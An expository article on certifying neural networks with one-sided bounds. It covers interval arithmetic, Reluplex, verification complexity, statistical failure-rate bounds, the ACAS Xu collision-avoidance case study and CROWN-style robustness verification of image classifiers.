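# Certifying the safety of learned systems with one-sided bounds, and the cost of what cannot be certified

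## What a one-sided bound proves and what it leaves undecided

Certifying a learned system means proving that it meets a precisely written property, or supporting that claim statistically at a stated confidence level. Most of these systems are neural networks, which are functions with many numerical parameters that engineers fit to data instead of writing by hand. Such networks label images, help to steer vehicles and, in prototypes, advise aircraft how to avoid each other, and in some of these uses one wrong output can kill people. The usual check is to run the network on many test inputs. But the possible inputs are effectively infinite, and *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) points out that a network that does well on a large sample may still go wrong on inputs outside it.

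Certification uses bounds because the quantity that decides whether a system is safe, such as the worst output over all permitted inputs or the true frequency of a rare failure, is often too hard to compute exactly. An upper bound on that quantity can be easy to compute, and if the bound is acceptable, the exact value must be too. But the bound may be unacceptable even when the exact value is fine, so some safe systems fail the test. The test also doesn't examine dangers left out of the property being certified.

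### The inequality behind a certificate

Let h be the system's true harm and T the largest acceptable harm. Nobody can compute h, but suppose some procedure yields a one-sided bound, a number U with a guarantee that h ≤ U. The difference U − h is the bound's looseness. If U ≤ T, then h ≤ T and the system passes. If U > T, the bound doesn't determine whether the harm is acceptable, since h may lie on either side of T.

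Showing that a system is unsafe requires a lower bound on h that exceeds T. A single input whose output exceeds T provides one, because the worst output is at least as large. Anyone can check such an input by running the network, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every permitted input.

The property to be proved is called the specification. For neural networks it usually has the form that Liu and colleagues use, which says that whenever the input lies in a set X, the output lies in a set Y. Much of what people want from a network does not fit this form. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a classifier of animal pictures. Specifying correctness would require a mathematical definition of when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could write one would probably not need the network. One can instead specify a narrower property such as robustness, which means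 that small changes to a given picture do not change its label, but a classifier can be perfectly robust around a picture that it labels wrongly.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with one input x, two units and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Only the first unit is on when x is positive, and only the second when x is negative, so y is the absolute value of x. The largest output is 1, so the specification y ≤ 1.5 holds. A person sees this at once, but the question is whether a mechanical procedure that also runs on thousands of units can prove it.

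Interval arithmetic is the simplest such procedure. It computes a range at each step instead of a single number. Here x and −x both lie in [−1, 1]. After the ReLU, each range is [0, 1], so the sum lies in [0, 2] and U = 2. Since U is above 1.5, this bound doesn't certify the claim, even though the claim is true.

The bound is loose because an output of 2 would require the first unit to output 1, which happens only at x = 1, and the second to output 1, which happens only at x = −1. The procedure adds the two ranges without accounting for the fact that both units read the same x. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, call this the dependency problem. They illustrate it with a five-neuron network that computes a steering angle from the distance (4 to 6) and angle (1 to 5) of an approaching aircraft. The steering angle must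 not exceed 20, but plain interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 22. To reach 22, one hidden unit would need distance 6 and angle 5 while the other needed distance 4 and angle 1.

One remedy is to split the inputs and bound each part separately. For the toy network, we can cut the range at 0. On [−1, 0] the first unit is always off and the second lies in [0, 1], so the sum is at most 1; on [0, 1] the roles swap. If every part is safe, the whole is safe. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) states and proves this rule as part of a verifier, a program that tries to prove or refute a specification for a given network. The bound for the whole range is now 1, which certifies the claim y ≤ 1.5. The bound depends on where the range is cut. A cut at c gives 1 + |c|, so a cut at 0.5 only just certifies the claim and a cut at 0.6 does not.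 In the steering example, halving the range of angles gives bounds of 16 and 20, which is enough.

Another remedy is to keep the dependence on the input for as long as possible. Wang and colleagues carry formulas in place of numbers where they can. The two hidden units of their steering network compute 2x + 3y and x + y, with x now the distance and y the angle, and the output is the difference, x + 2y, which is at most 16. That is the true maximum, and no splitting was necessary. The trick works because both units stay on over the whole input range. When a unit may be on or off, Wang and colleagues revert to plain numbers for it, so on the toy network their formulas gain nothing until someone has cut the range at 0. (A linear relaxation, which replaces each unit by a few linear inequalities, gives 1 without any cut.)

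Wang and colleagues prove that, for networks of this type, repeatedly halving the input ranges brings the bound as close to the truth as one likes in a finite number of steps, but that number can be enormous. Halving each input's range once makes 32 boxes for a network with five inputs and 2^784 for a 28-by-28-pixel image. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that input splitting becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows.

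Choosing, during training, a network that fits the data and has tight interval bounds does not always avoid the trouble, because such a network may not exist. According to *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), there is a one-dimensional dataset of three points on which interval analysis cannot completely prove the robustness of any feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its shape.

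### Verdicts, errors and their names

A verifier can finish with a proof, with a counterexample, or with neither. The case is then proved, refuted or unresolved; Liu and colleagues write "holds", "violated" and "unknown". On the toy network, plain interval arithmetic leaves y ≤ 1.5 unresolved. The claim y ≤ 0.8 is false, and the input x = 1 refutes it. Setting the verdicts against the truth gives the possible errors:

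| Verdict | The case meets the specification | The case violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | correct certificate | false certificate |
| Refuted by a checked counterexample | impossible | correct refutation |
| Unresolved | false negative | certificate rightly withheld |

A procedure is sound if it never certifies a case that violates the specification, and complete if it certifies every case that meets the specification. Either property alone is not much use, since a program that answers "unresolved" to everything is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, as the toy network shows.

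Papers differ on whether a robust input that fails to get a certificate is a false negative or a false positive. For Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, the positive outcome is a certificate, so such an input is a false negative. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains soundness and completeness through hypothesis testing, with the existence of the undesired event as the hypothesis. A positive is then a detected danger, so the same input is a false positive, or false alarm. The word "violated" can also mislead. Liu and colleagues note that a solver working with an over-estimate of the possible outputs may return "violated" although the property holds. If such a solver computed the range [0, 2] for the toy network, it would report a violation of y ≤ 1.5 that no input can produce. A report of violation without a concrete input is best read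 as "unresolved".

A sound method should not produce false certificates. Maleki and Adibi certify an input when an upper bound on its worst-case margin of error is below zero, so the true margin is also below zero. A rounding or coding error in the program can still break this mathematical guarantee. To address this risk, Gokavarapu's design uses a separate checker to confirm certificates in exact rational arithmetic, so a reader need not trust the search that found them.

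The table has no column for uncovered hazards, which are dangers outside the specification. The certificate for the toy network covers only inputs between −1 and 1. At x = 2 the output is 2, well over the limit, and the certificate is still correct. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) provides a real example. It proved several properties of networks that issue turning advice to aircraft, for example that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead under stated conditions. It left to future work whether following the advice avoids collisions. Tighter bounds would not have answered that question, because it was not in the specification.

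### Why exact answers are expensive

Exact methods exist for ReLU networks and have no false negatives, but they can take too long to run. Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network maps some input within given linear limits to an output within given linear limits is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every instance. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

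The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If a, b and c are the values of a clause's three terms, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. A network can compute this for each of n clauses and add up the results. The sum reaches n only if every clause is satisfied, so anyone who could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n could solve the puzzle quickly. Since the network's inputs need not be 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues add units that force each input close to one or the other.

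Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired two flaws in this proof. It assumed without argument that a violating input, if there is one, can be written in reasonably few digits, and the step that forces inputs towards 0 or 1 was faulty. The theorem still holds, even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, so restricting the problem to shallow networks does not make it easy.

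Their repair also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of on-off patterns the ReLU units can take, up to 2^n for n units. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear and the remaining question is a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. The toy network has two units and four conceivable patterns, but only two of them occur apart from the single point x = 0, so one cut was enough. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the whole problem is solvable in polynomial time when the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit.

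Proving safety is the complement of finding a violation. It means showing that a claim holds for all inputs, a problem Bollig classifies as coNP-complete. A violation always has short evidence, which is the offending input. Nobody knows a form of evidence for the absence of violations that is always short, and complexity theorists generally doubt that one exists.

Unless P = NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network, though it can have any two of these properties. A sound verifier that is complete may take exponential time on some networks, and one that is fast may leave some cases unresolved. This worst-case result doesn't establish how hard it is to verify the networks people actually build. Katz and colleagues expected their program to perform poorly in the worst case, but found that it could ignore or discard many of the ReLU units during the search, which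 cut the search space by an order of magnitude or more. How loose a particular bound is on a particular network also has to be measured.

### When the bound comes from trials

Sometimes no one can write down the permitted inputs or reason about the system's internals, but one can run it many times. The quantity to bound is then a failure rate p. If the trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Choose a small number α, usually 0.05, and look for the value of p at which a clean run has exactly that chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = α gives the upper bound

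p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

If no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate for α = 0.05 is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure bound the rate at about 1%, and 3,000 at about 0.1%. A bound of one in a million takes roughly three million trials without a failure.

The 95% confidence describes the test procedure. A system whose failure rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of a clean run long enough to pass, so the procedure allows some false certificates by design but limits their rate. A system that has passed is not necessarily safe with probability 95%, because that probability also depends on what share of the systems tested are unsafe.

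A bound on a failure rate is also weaker than a proof over all inputs. Suppose a tester draws x at random between −1 and 1 to check the false claim that the toy network never exceeds 0.999. The claim fails on one draw in a thousand, so 1,000 draws have a 37% chance of showing no failure. The tester then reports a failure rate of at most 0.3%. That is true, since the actual rate is 0.1%, but the violating inputs still exist, and someone who can choose the inputs, such as an attacker, will use them. The bound also applies only to the distribution the testers sampled, so it does not cover any change in conditions after the trials.

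False negatives also occur here, and they can be the usual outcome when failures are rare. Suppose the acceptable failure rate is 0.1%, so that certification requires 2,995 clean trials. A system with half that rate, 0.05%, gets through them without a failure only 22% of the time, so nearly four in five attempts would deny a certificate to a system that deserves one. The cause is having too few trials to tell 0.05% from 0.1%, not a mathematically loose bound.

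### Counting the safe cases that went uncertified

We can bound the number of false negatives, the safe cases that a verifier fails to prove safe, even though nobody has established which unresolved cases are safe. Suppose a sound verifier examines 100 cases, proves 55 safe, refutes 30 with checked counterexamples and leaves 15 unresolved. Then between 55 and 70 of the cases are safe. If k of the unresolved cases are safe, the verifier has missed k of the 55 + k safe cases. This fraction grows with k, from zero when none of the unresolved cases are safe to 15/70, or about 21%, when all of them are.

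The counterexamples narrow the range considerably. Without them, we would know only that 55 cases were certified and 45 were not, so the number of safe cases could be anything from 55 to 100 and the missed share could be as high as 45%. Of the 85 settled cases, 55 are safe, but the safe share of the unresolved cases could be quite different, since they may be unresolved because they lie close to the limit.

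Maleki and Adibi use the same interval for image classifiers. The share of inputs with a certificate is a lower bound on the truly robust share, and one minus the success rate of a strong attack is an upper bound. In one of their examples, on handwritten digits, a verifier that needs little computation certified 14% of the inputs, one that needs more certified 22%, and the two in sequence certified 36%, while at most 48% could be robust. The combination beat the second verifier because that one failed to converge on some inputs. The combination therefore missed at most 12 of every 48 robust inputs, or 25%. Running a tighter verifier on the same inputs also gives a minimum for how many a looser one missed. Since 36% of the inputs are known to be robust and the first verifier certified 14%, it missed between 61% and 71% of the robust ones.

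### When it pays to use only certified cases

Whether a false-negative rate of 25% or 60% is tolerable depends on what the errors cost. Let s be the share of cases that are safe, B the benefit of using a safe case, L the loss from using an unsafe one, and F the share of safe cases that the verifier fails to certify. Using every case yields sB − (1 − s)L on average. Using only certified cases yields s(1 − F)B, provided that the verifier is sound, and a case left unused is worth nothing either way. The certified-only policy is better when

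(1 − s)L > sFB.

The left side is the loss avoided and the right side is the benefit forgone. Take s = 0.99, F = 0.4 and B = 1, so that the benefit forgone is 0.396 per case. If L = 100, the loss avoided is 1, and the restriction yields 0.594 per case, compared with −0.01 for using everything. If L = 10, the loss avoided is 0.1, and using everything yields 0.89, while the restriction still yields 0.594. The two policies break even at L = 39.6, so a verifier that rejects two in five safe cases can be worth using when failures are catastrophic, but not when they are minor.

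Nobody observes s or F directly, but counts like those in the previous example are sometimes enough to compare certified-only use with indiscriminate use. The share of all cases that are safe but uncertified, sF, cannot exceed the unresolved share, and the unsafe share, 1 − s, is at least the refuted share. With 30 cases refuted and 15 unresolved, certified-only use avoids a loss of at least 0.30L and forgoes a benefit of at most 0.15B. It is therefore better than indiscriminate use whenever L is more than half of B, however many of the 15 unresolved cases are safe.

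A user who has the counterexamples will discard the refuted cases and must then decide what to do with the unresolved ones. An unresolved case is worth using if its probability of being safe exceeds L/(L + B), where L is the loss from using an unsafe case and B is the benefit from using a safe one. With B = 1, this threshold is about 91% for L = 10 and 99% for L = 100. The verifier does not provide this probability, so the user has to estimate it from other evidence, such as testing or experience with similar cases. A bound above the limit is not in itself a reason to estimate a low probability.

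The rule also assumes that withholding a case causes no loss. That is roughly right for a document scanner that can pass a doubtful page to a clerk, but clearly wrong for a warning system that gives no output when it withholds a case. If each withheld case adds a loss of C, the result of the example with L = 100 changes sign once C is above about 1.5, because the certified-only policy withholds about 41% of all cases.

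## Collision avoidance in aircraft with the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it compares the course of its own aircraft, the ownship, with that of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). A prototype built from small neural networks has been a common test case for verifiers since 2017. Researchers have proved many properties of the prototype's individual advisories, but have also found encounters in which following the advisories leads to a collision.

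### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu's designers computed scores for its advisories offline. They described an encounter by seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the ownship, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. They then used dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible outcomes to the best action in each situation, to score every advisory at every point on a grid of these quantities. In flight, the system looks up the nearest grid point and issues the advisory with the best score.

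The table was too big for the computers on existing aircraft. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that it held 600 million numbers and took up more than 2 gigabytes, even after being thinned by a factor of 180. They wanted a version under 120 megabytes, because certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. A neural network trained to reproduce the scores needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long to run. They removed the delay by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation, so that only one has to run at a time. Each network has five inputs (the remaining quantities) and five outputs (the scores). In the closely related prototype that verifiers work on, each network has 300 ReLU units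 in six layers, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Compression introduces errors, and a small error in a score can change the advisory because the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores. In training, Julian and colleagues therefore gave a heavier penalty to errors that could change the ranking. Their single large network still disagreed with the table at 2% of the grid points, or about 2.4 million of 120 million. Some disagreements are harmless or even helpful. In one simulated encounter, the small networks advised a turn seven seconds earlier than the table did and avoided a near-collision. Over 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the final set of networks had a near-collision rate of 1.45 in 10,000, close to the table's 1.47. But the advice can be badly wrong in a small region of inputs even when the average over simulations looks fine,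 so Katz and colleagues set out to prove properties for every input in a given range.

### How Reluplex searches for a violation

They wrote down ten properties, each with its own input range. Three of them are:

- Property 3 covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the ownship, with both aircraft faster than about 960 feet per second. "Clear of conflict" must not have the best score.
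- Property 5 covers an intruder 250 to 400 feet away, 11 to 23 degrees to the left and flying in nearly the opposite direction, with neither aircraft faster than 400 feet per second. The advisory must be "strong right".
- Property 8 covers an intruder behind and to the right at any distance up to 60,760 feet, flying in roughly the same direction, with both speeds between 600 and 1,200 feet per second. Vertical separation will last another 100 seconds and the previous advisory was "weak left". The advisory must be "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again.

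Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, looks for an input that violates such a property. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities, and works as follows:

1. Give each ReLU unit two variables, one for the value going in and one for the value coming out. The network's weights then become linear equations, and the input range and the violation being sought become limits on the variables.
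2. Start with every variable at zero. The equations hold, but some variables may be outside their limits. Move these back one at a time, adjusting other variables so that the equations stay true.
3. Once all limits hold, look for a unit whose output variable does not match its input variable. Change one of the two and go back to step 2.
4. If the same unit has needed five repairs, split the problem into one branch where the unit is on and another where it is off. In either branch the unit is just another linear equation.
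5. Throughout, use the limits on some variables to tighten the limits on others. This often settles whether a unit is on or off without a split.

The search succeeds if it finds values that satisfy every constraint, since these describe a real input with a forbidden output. A branch fails if some variable is outside its limits and no other variable can change in the direction needed to bring it back.

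The toy network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, illustrates both outcomes. Suppose we ask whether y can reach 0.9. Reluplex could set y to 0.9, then the first unit's output to 0.9 to preserve the sum, then that unit's input and x to 0.9. The second unit now receives −0.9 and outputs zero, as it should, so x = 0.9 is a solution, found without splitting. If we ask instead whether y can reach 1.5, repairing one unit always violates another constraint, and eventually the algorithm splits on the first unit. If that unit is on, x is at least zero, the second unit must be off, and y equals x, which is at most 1. If it is off, y equals −x, which is also at most 1. Neither branch has a solution, so y cannot reach 1.5.

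If every branch fails, this proves that no input violates the property, because no step can discard a violation. Suppose a violating input exists, and the network's variables take certain values when it runs on that input. Rearranging the equations does not change their solutions, so these values still satisfy them. The tightened limits follow from the equations and the earlier limits, so the values stay within them too. At a split, the unit is either on or off for this input, so the values satisfy the constraints of at least one branch. That branch cannot fail, because these values satisfy its equations and keep every variable within its limits.

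Splitting on 300 units could produce up to 2^300 branches, but Katz and colleagues often needed to split on only about a tenth of the units to settle the rest. Their program used floating-point arithmetic for speed. It regularly checked the accumulated rounding error and rebuilt its equations when the error grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

### Results in 2017 and the 2025 competition

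The table gives their results, with the total running time of the searches that finished.

| Property | Networks proved | Refuted | Unresolved | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
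| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away: not "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder near, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 |
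| 10. Distant intruder, after "strong left": "clear" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

Of 171 combinations of a property and a network, Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and left five unresolved. So between 130 and 135 of them meet the specification, and the false-negative rate is at most 5 in 135, or just under 4%. The finished searches took a little over ten days of computing in total. Older solvers did much worse on eight simpler queries, with four hours allowed for each. The commercial solver Gurobi answered three, and four general-purpose logic solvers answered at most two each. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

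The 35 refutations of property 2 led to no repairs. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable, which means the property was too strict. The refutation of property 8 exposed a fault in the network, whose output differed from the lookup table, as simulations had already suggested. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain it.

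The same networks are now a benchmark in an annual competition for verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 186 instances, made by checking properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Each instance has a time limit of 116 seconds, which keeps the whole set within six hours. Reluplex would have struggled under that limit, since even property 4, its quickest, took about five minutes per network on average. Hardware has also changed since then, so better algorithms do not account for all of the difference in speed.

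The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had the top score on every regular benchmark under one of the two scoring schemes, so no competitor scored higher on ACAS Xu under that scheme. Scores are relative to the best tool, so a top score does not mean that the tool settled all 186 instances. Two other participants complained that many established instances are either too easy or too hard, and they used some from ACAS Xu to make more difficult ones. This suggests indirectly that the original problems no longer separate the tools well.

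### From single advisories to whole encounters

Each of the ten properties concerns one run of one network, but whether the aircraft collide depends on a long series of advisories and on how the aircraft move in between. In Property 3, for example, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart that approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn shifts the ownship sideways by only about 22 feet. If they are at the same altitude, any advisory comes too late, and a proof that the network does not output "clear of conflict" at that moment has little bearing on whether they collide.

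Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed complete encounters. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, and counts as unsafe if they later come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, the usual definition of a near mid-air collision. The analysis favours the system by assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory exactly and at once. A real system would also have to cope with manoeuvring intruders, noise and delay, but Bak and Tran reasoned that it should at least be safe without them.

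The method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the network. The rounded system has finitely many possible inputs, and running the network on any of them gives its advisory. The method then works backwards from all possible collisions, which fall into 1,267,200 groups on a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. For each group and the advisory that came just before it, the equations of motion give exactly the states the aircraft could have been in one second earlier. The method runs the relevant networks on the grid cells that contain those states and keeps only the cells in which the networks would have issued that advisory. Then it goes back another second. If it runs out of earlier states, no encounter leads to that group of collisions. If it reaches a state outside the system's range, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

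Such an encounter was found in the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay is safe, they halve the grid spacing and search again. They prove that this process ends by either proving the rounded system safe or finding a real collision in the original one. For the full range of speeds, the process usually found a real collision in less than a minute.

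In one of these encounters, the ownship flies at 114 feet per second and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100. The ownship is already clear of the intruder's path, and the published starting positions and speeds imply that the two would pass about 4,250 feet apart if neither turned. When the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the system advises a weak right turn. Every later advisory is also a right turn, and 54 seconds after the first one the aircraft are only 254 feet apart, so the advisories have caused a collision.

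The collision is an uncovered hazard and does not contradict the 2017 proofs, because none of the states in that encounter lies within the input range of any of the ten properties. The speeds alone exclude eight of them, property 6 requires nearly opposite headings, and property 7 requires a large vertical separation. Adding a few more properties of single advisories might not have helped much, because a gentle turn at a distance of ten miles looks wrong only when one follows the encounter to its end.

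Another collision, with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second, appears to have a different cause. Late in the encounter, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. At that point the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, although the physical situation has barely changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

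### Collisions that random testing rarely finds

Random simulation finds some of these failures but misses others. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude and found an average of 17 collisions per batch, nearly all with a slow ownship and a fast intruder. The slowest intruder in these collisions flew at 928 feet per second, so the 150 million trials found no collision like the one at 390 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 collisions per batch. Most of those batches contain no collision, and a tester who ran one collision-free batch could correctly report a failure rate below about two in a million at 95% confidence.

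Since the full proof had failed, Bak and Tran looked for conditions under which the system is safe. They proved the rounded system safe for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and all intruder speeds, which took 32 minutes on a large server. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found a collision using the original networks. The certified speeds make up 18% of the design range of 100 to 1,200 feet per second and start at about 590 knots, faster than airliners cruise. An operator who flew only under certified conditions would give up most ordinary flights, although the great majority of encounters at other speeds end safely.

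The certificate is also limited to the networks with the rounding step in front of them, so it would cover an aircraft only if the aircraft used that step. Bak and Tran check for collisions only once a second, and at a closing speed above 1,000 feet per second, an intruder can cross the whole danger zone between two checks. They point out that enlarging the sets of states by a suitable margin would extend the analysis to continuous time.

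Whether these findings make the system unacceptable depends on the standard used to judge it. Aviation engineers normally compare the number of near-collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters, since no system can guarantee safety against a faster aircraft that is trying to hit it. A system can reduce the number of near-collisions overall and still cause some collisions. Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the original table, so their results don't establish that compression caused the problems. For a very fast intruder that the system detects too late, they suggest extending the system's range, so that problem may come as much from the original design as from the networks.

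### Approval for flight

None of these papers reports that an aviation authority approved the networks for flight. They also don't establish whether one has done so since, or what regulators required of formal proofs in 2025 and 2026. Julian and colleagues mention a successful 2014 flight test of ACAS Xu on a NASA aircraft, but that was two years before the first paper on compressing its table into a network. In 2018 they called using neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics "unprecedented" and hoped that Reluplex might lead to a way of certifying them.

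In a text that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, the avionics company Collins Aerospace argues that learned components in safety-critical aircraft functions will need high-assurance design and verification to win approval from authorities, and that checking the trained network is a crucial step in showing that it has no unintended functions. This is a manufacturer's view, not a regulatory requirement, although the company published a report on formal methods for learned components with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in April 2023.

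The networks that Collins supplied to the competition estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last, mainly for planning maintenance, which is less urgent than avoiding collisions. Some of the properties to be proved require the estimate to stay stable when sensor readings change by 5% to 40%, and others require it to lie in an expected range for given inputs. These too are properties of a single output, but an operator without a certificate for some range of inputs could rely on scheduled inspections instead.

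## Image classifiers under small pixel changes

An image classifier takes thousands of numbers as input, compared with five for the ACAS Xu networks. Changes too small for a person to notice can make the classifier label a picture differently. Computer scientists call the altered pictures adversarial examples. Much of the research on verifying neural networks tries to prove, one picture at a time, that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of the original.

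### From labels to margins

The usual test set is CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs in ten classes such as ship and frog. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The values run from 0 to 255, and verifiers usually divide them by 255. The specification sets a limit ε and requires the label to stay the same when each value changes by at most ε. With ε = 2/255, every value may move up or down by as much as two steps, independently of the others. Even if the values move only in whole steps, this allows up to 5^3072 pictures, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

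A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin over a rival class is the correct class's score minus the rival's. The label stays correct if all nine margins are positive for every permitted picture, so a verifier computes a lower bound on each margin. In the notation used earlier, the harm h is the smallest margin with its sign reversed, and it must stay below zero. A lower bound of 0.3 rules out a rival, but a lower bound of −0.1 leaves the case unresolved.

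### Two lines for each undecided unit

Suppose that a ReLU unit's input z lies between l and u. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is undecided, and its graph is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex region around that graph is the triangle with these three corners. For an output a, the triangle corresponds to three inequalities:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

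Interval arithmetic keeps only the output's range, from 0 to u, and discards how the output depends on z. CROWN (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*) instead bounds the output between two lines. The upper line is the long edge of the triangle, and the lower line is αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. The closely related method DeepPoly uses only the slopes 0 and 1 (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025, *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*). A common rule is to choose the slope that leaves less area between the two lines, which is 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 if it is smaller.

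The verifier then works backwards from the margin to the pixels, a procedure known as back-substitution:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each output by one of its lines. For a lower bound on the margin, use the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative.
3. The margin is now bounded by a linear function of that layer's inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Substitute those sums, collect terms, and repeat until only pixel values remain.
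4. The result is a linear function that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over the permitted pictures is its value at the original picture minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, since in the worst case every pixel value moves by ε in the harmful direction.

The verifier needs l and u for each undecided unit before it can draw the lines. It computes them with the same procedure, one layer at a time. In 2018, CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 units.

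This method is better than interval arithmetic because it collects terms. In the toy network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, the upper lines of the two units are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. When they are added, x cancels and the upper bound is 1, which is the true maximum, whereas interval arithmetic gave 2.

With slopes α and β, the lower lines sum to (α − β)x, so the lower bound depends on the slopes. Equal slopes give the true minimum of 0, but slopes of 1 and 0 give −1, which is worse than the 0 that interval arithmetic finds. A later version, α-CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to improve the final bound. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks interval arithmetic as the fastest and loosest of the three methods, followed by DeepPoly, which needs one backward pass, and α-CROWN, which is slower but tighter.

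### When the lines are not enough

Some bounds stay loose whatever the slopes. Consider

t = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½), for x between −1 and 1.

The output is zero for negative x, rises to ½ at x = ½ and falls back to zero at x = 1. We bound it from above using the first unit's upper line and the second unit's lower line, which gives (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − ½). At x = ½ this equals ¾ for every α, so the bound's maximum cannot be below ¾. Setting α = ¼ gives a maximum of ¾. The method therefore cannot prove the claim t ≤ 0.6, even though the claim is true because the output never exceeds ½.

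Branch and bound resolves this by splitting on whether a unit is on or off, as Reluplex does. If the first unit is on, x is at least 0 and the unit's output is exactly x. The second unit's input then lies between −½ and ½, and a slope of ½ gives an upper bound of x − (x − ½) = ½. If the first unit is off, the second is off too and t is zero. The largest output is therefore ½.

A verifier for image classifiers does the same with thousands of units. It splits on a unit that seems to cause much of the looseness in the bounds, recomputes them in both branches, drops any branch whose margins are all positive, and splits the rest again. The number of branches can still double with each further unit it splits on.

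Extra time may then achieve little. Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, the competition winner mentioned earlier, on networks not trained to be easy to verify. For a handwritten-digit classifier with only 500 ReLU units, attacks showed that at most 90% of images could be robust. The verifier proved 33% robust with a limit of 10 seconds per image and 40% with a limit of 2,000 seconds, which still left half of all images unresolved. On a CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 units and ε = 2/255, the same increase in time raised the proved share from 34% to 42%, out of a possible 62%.

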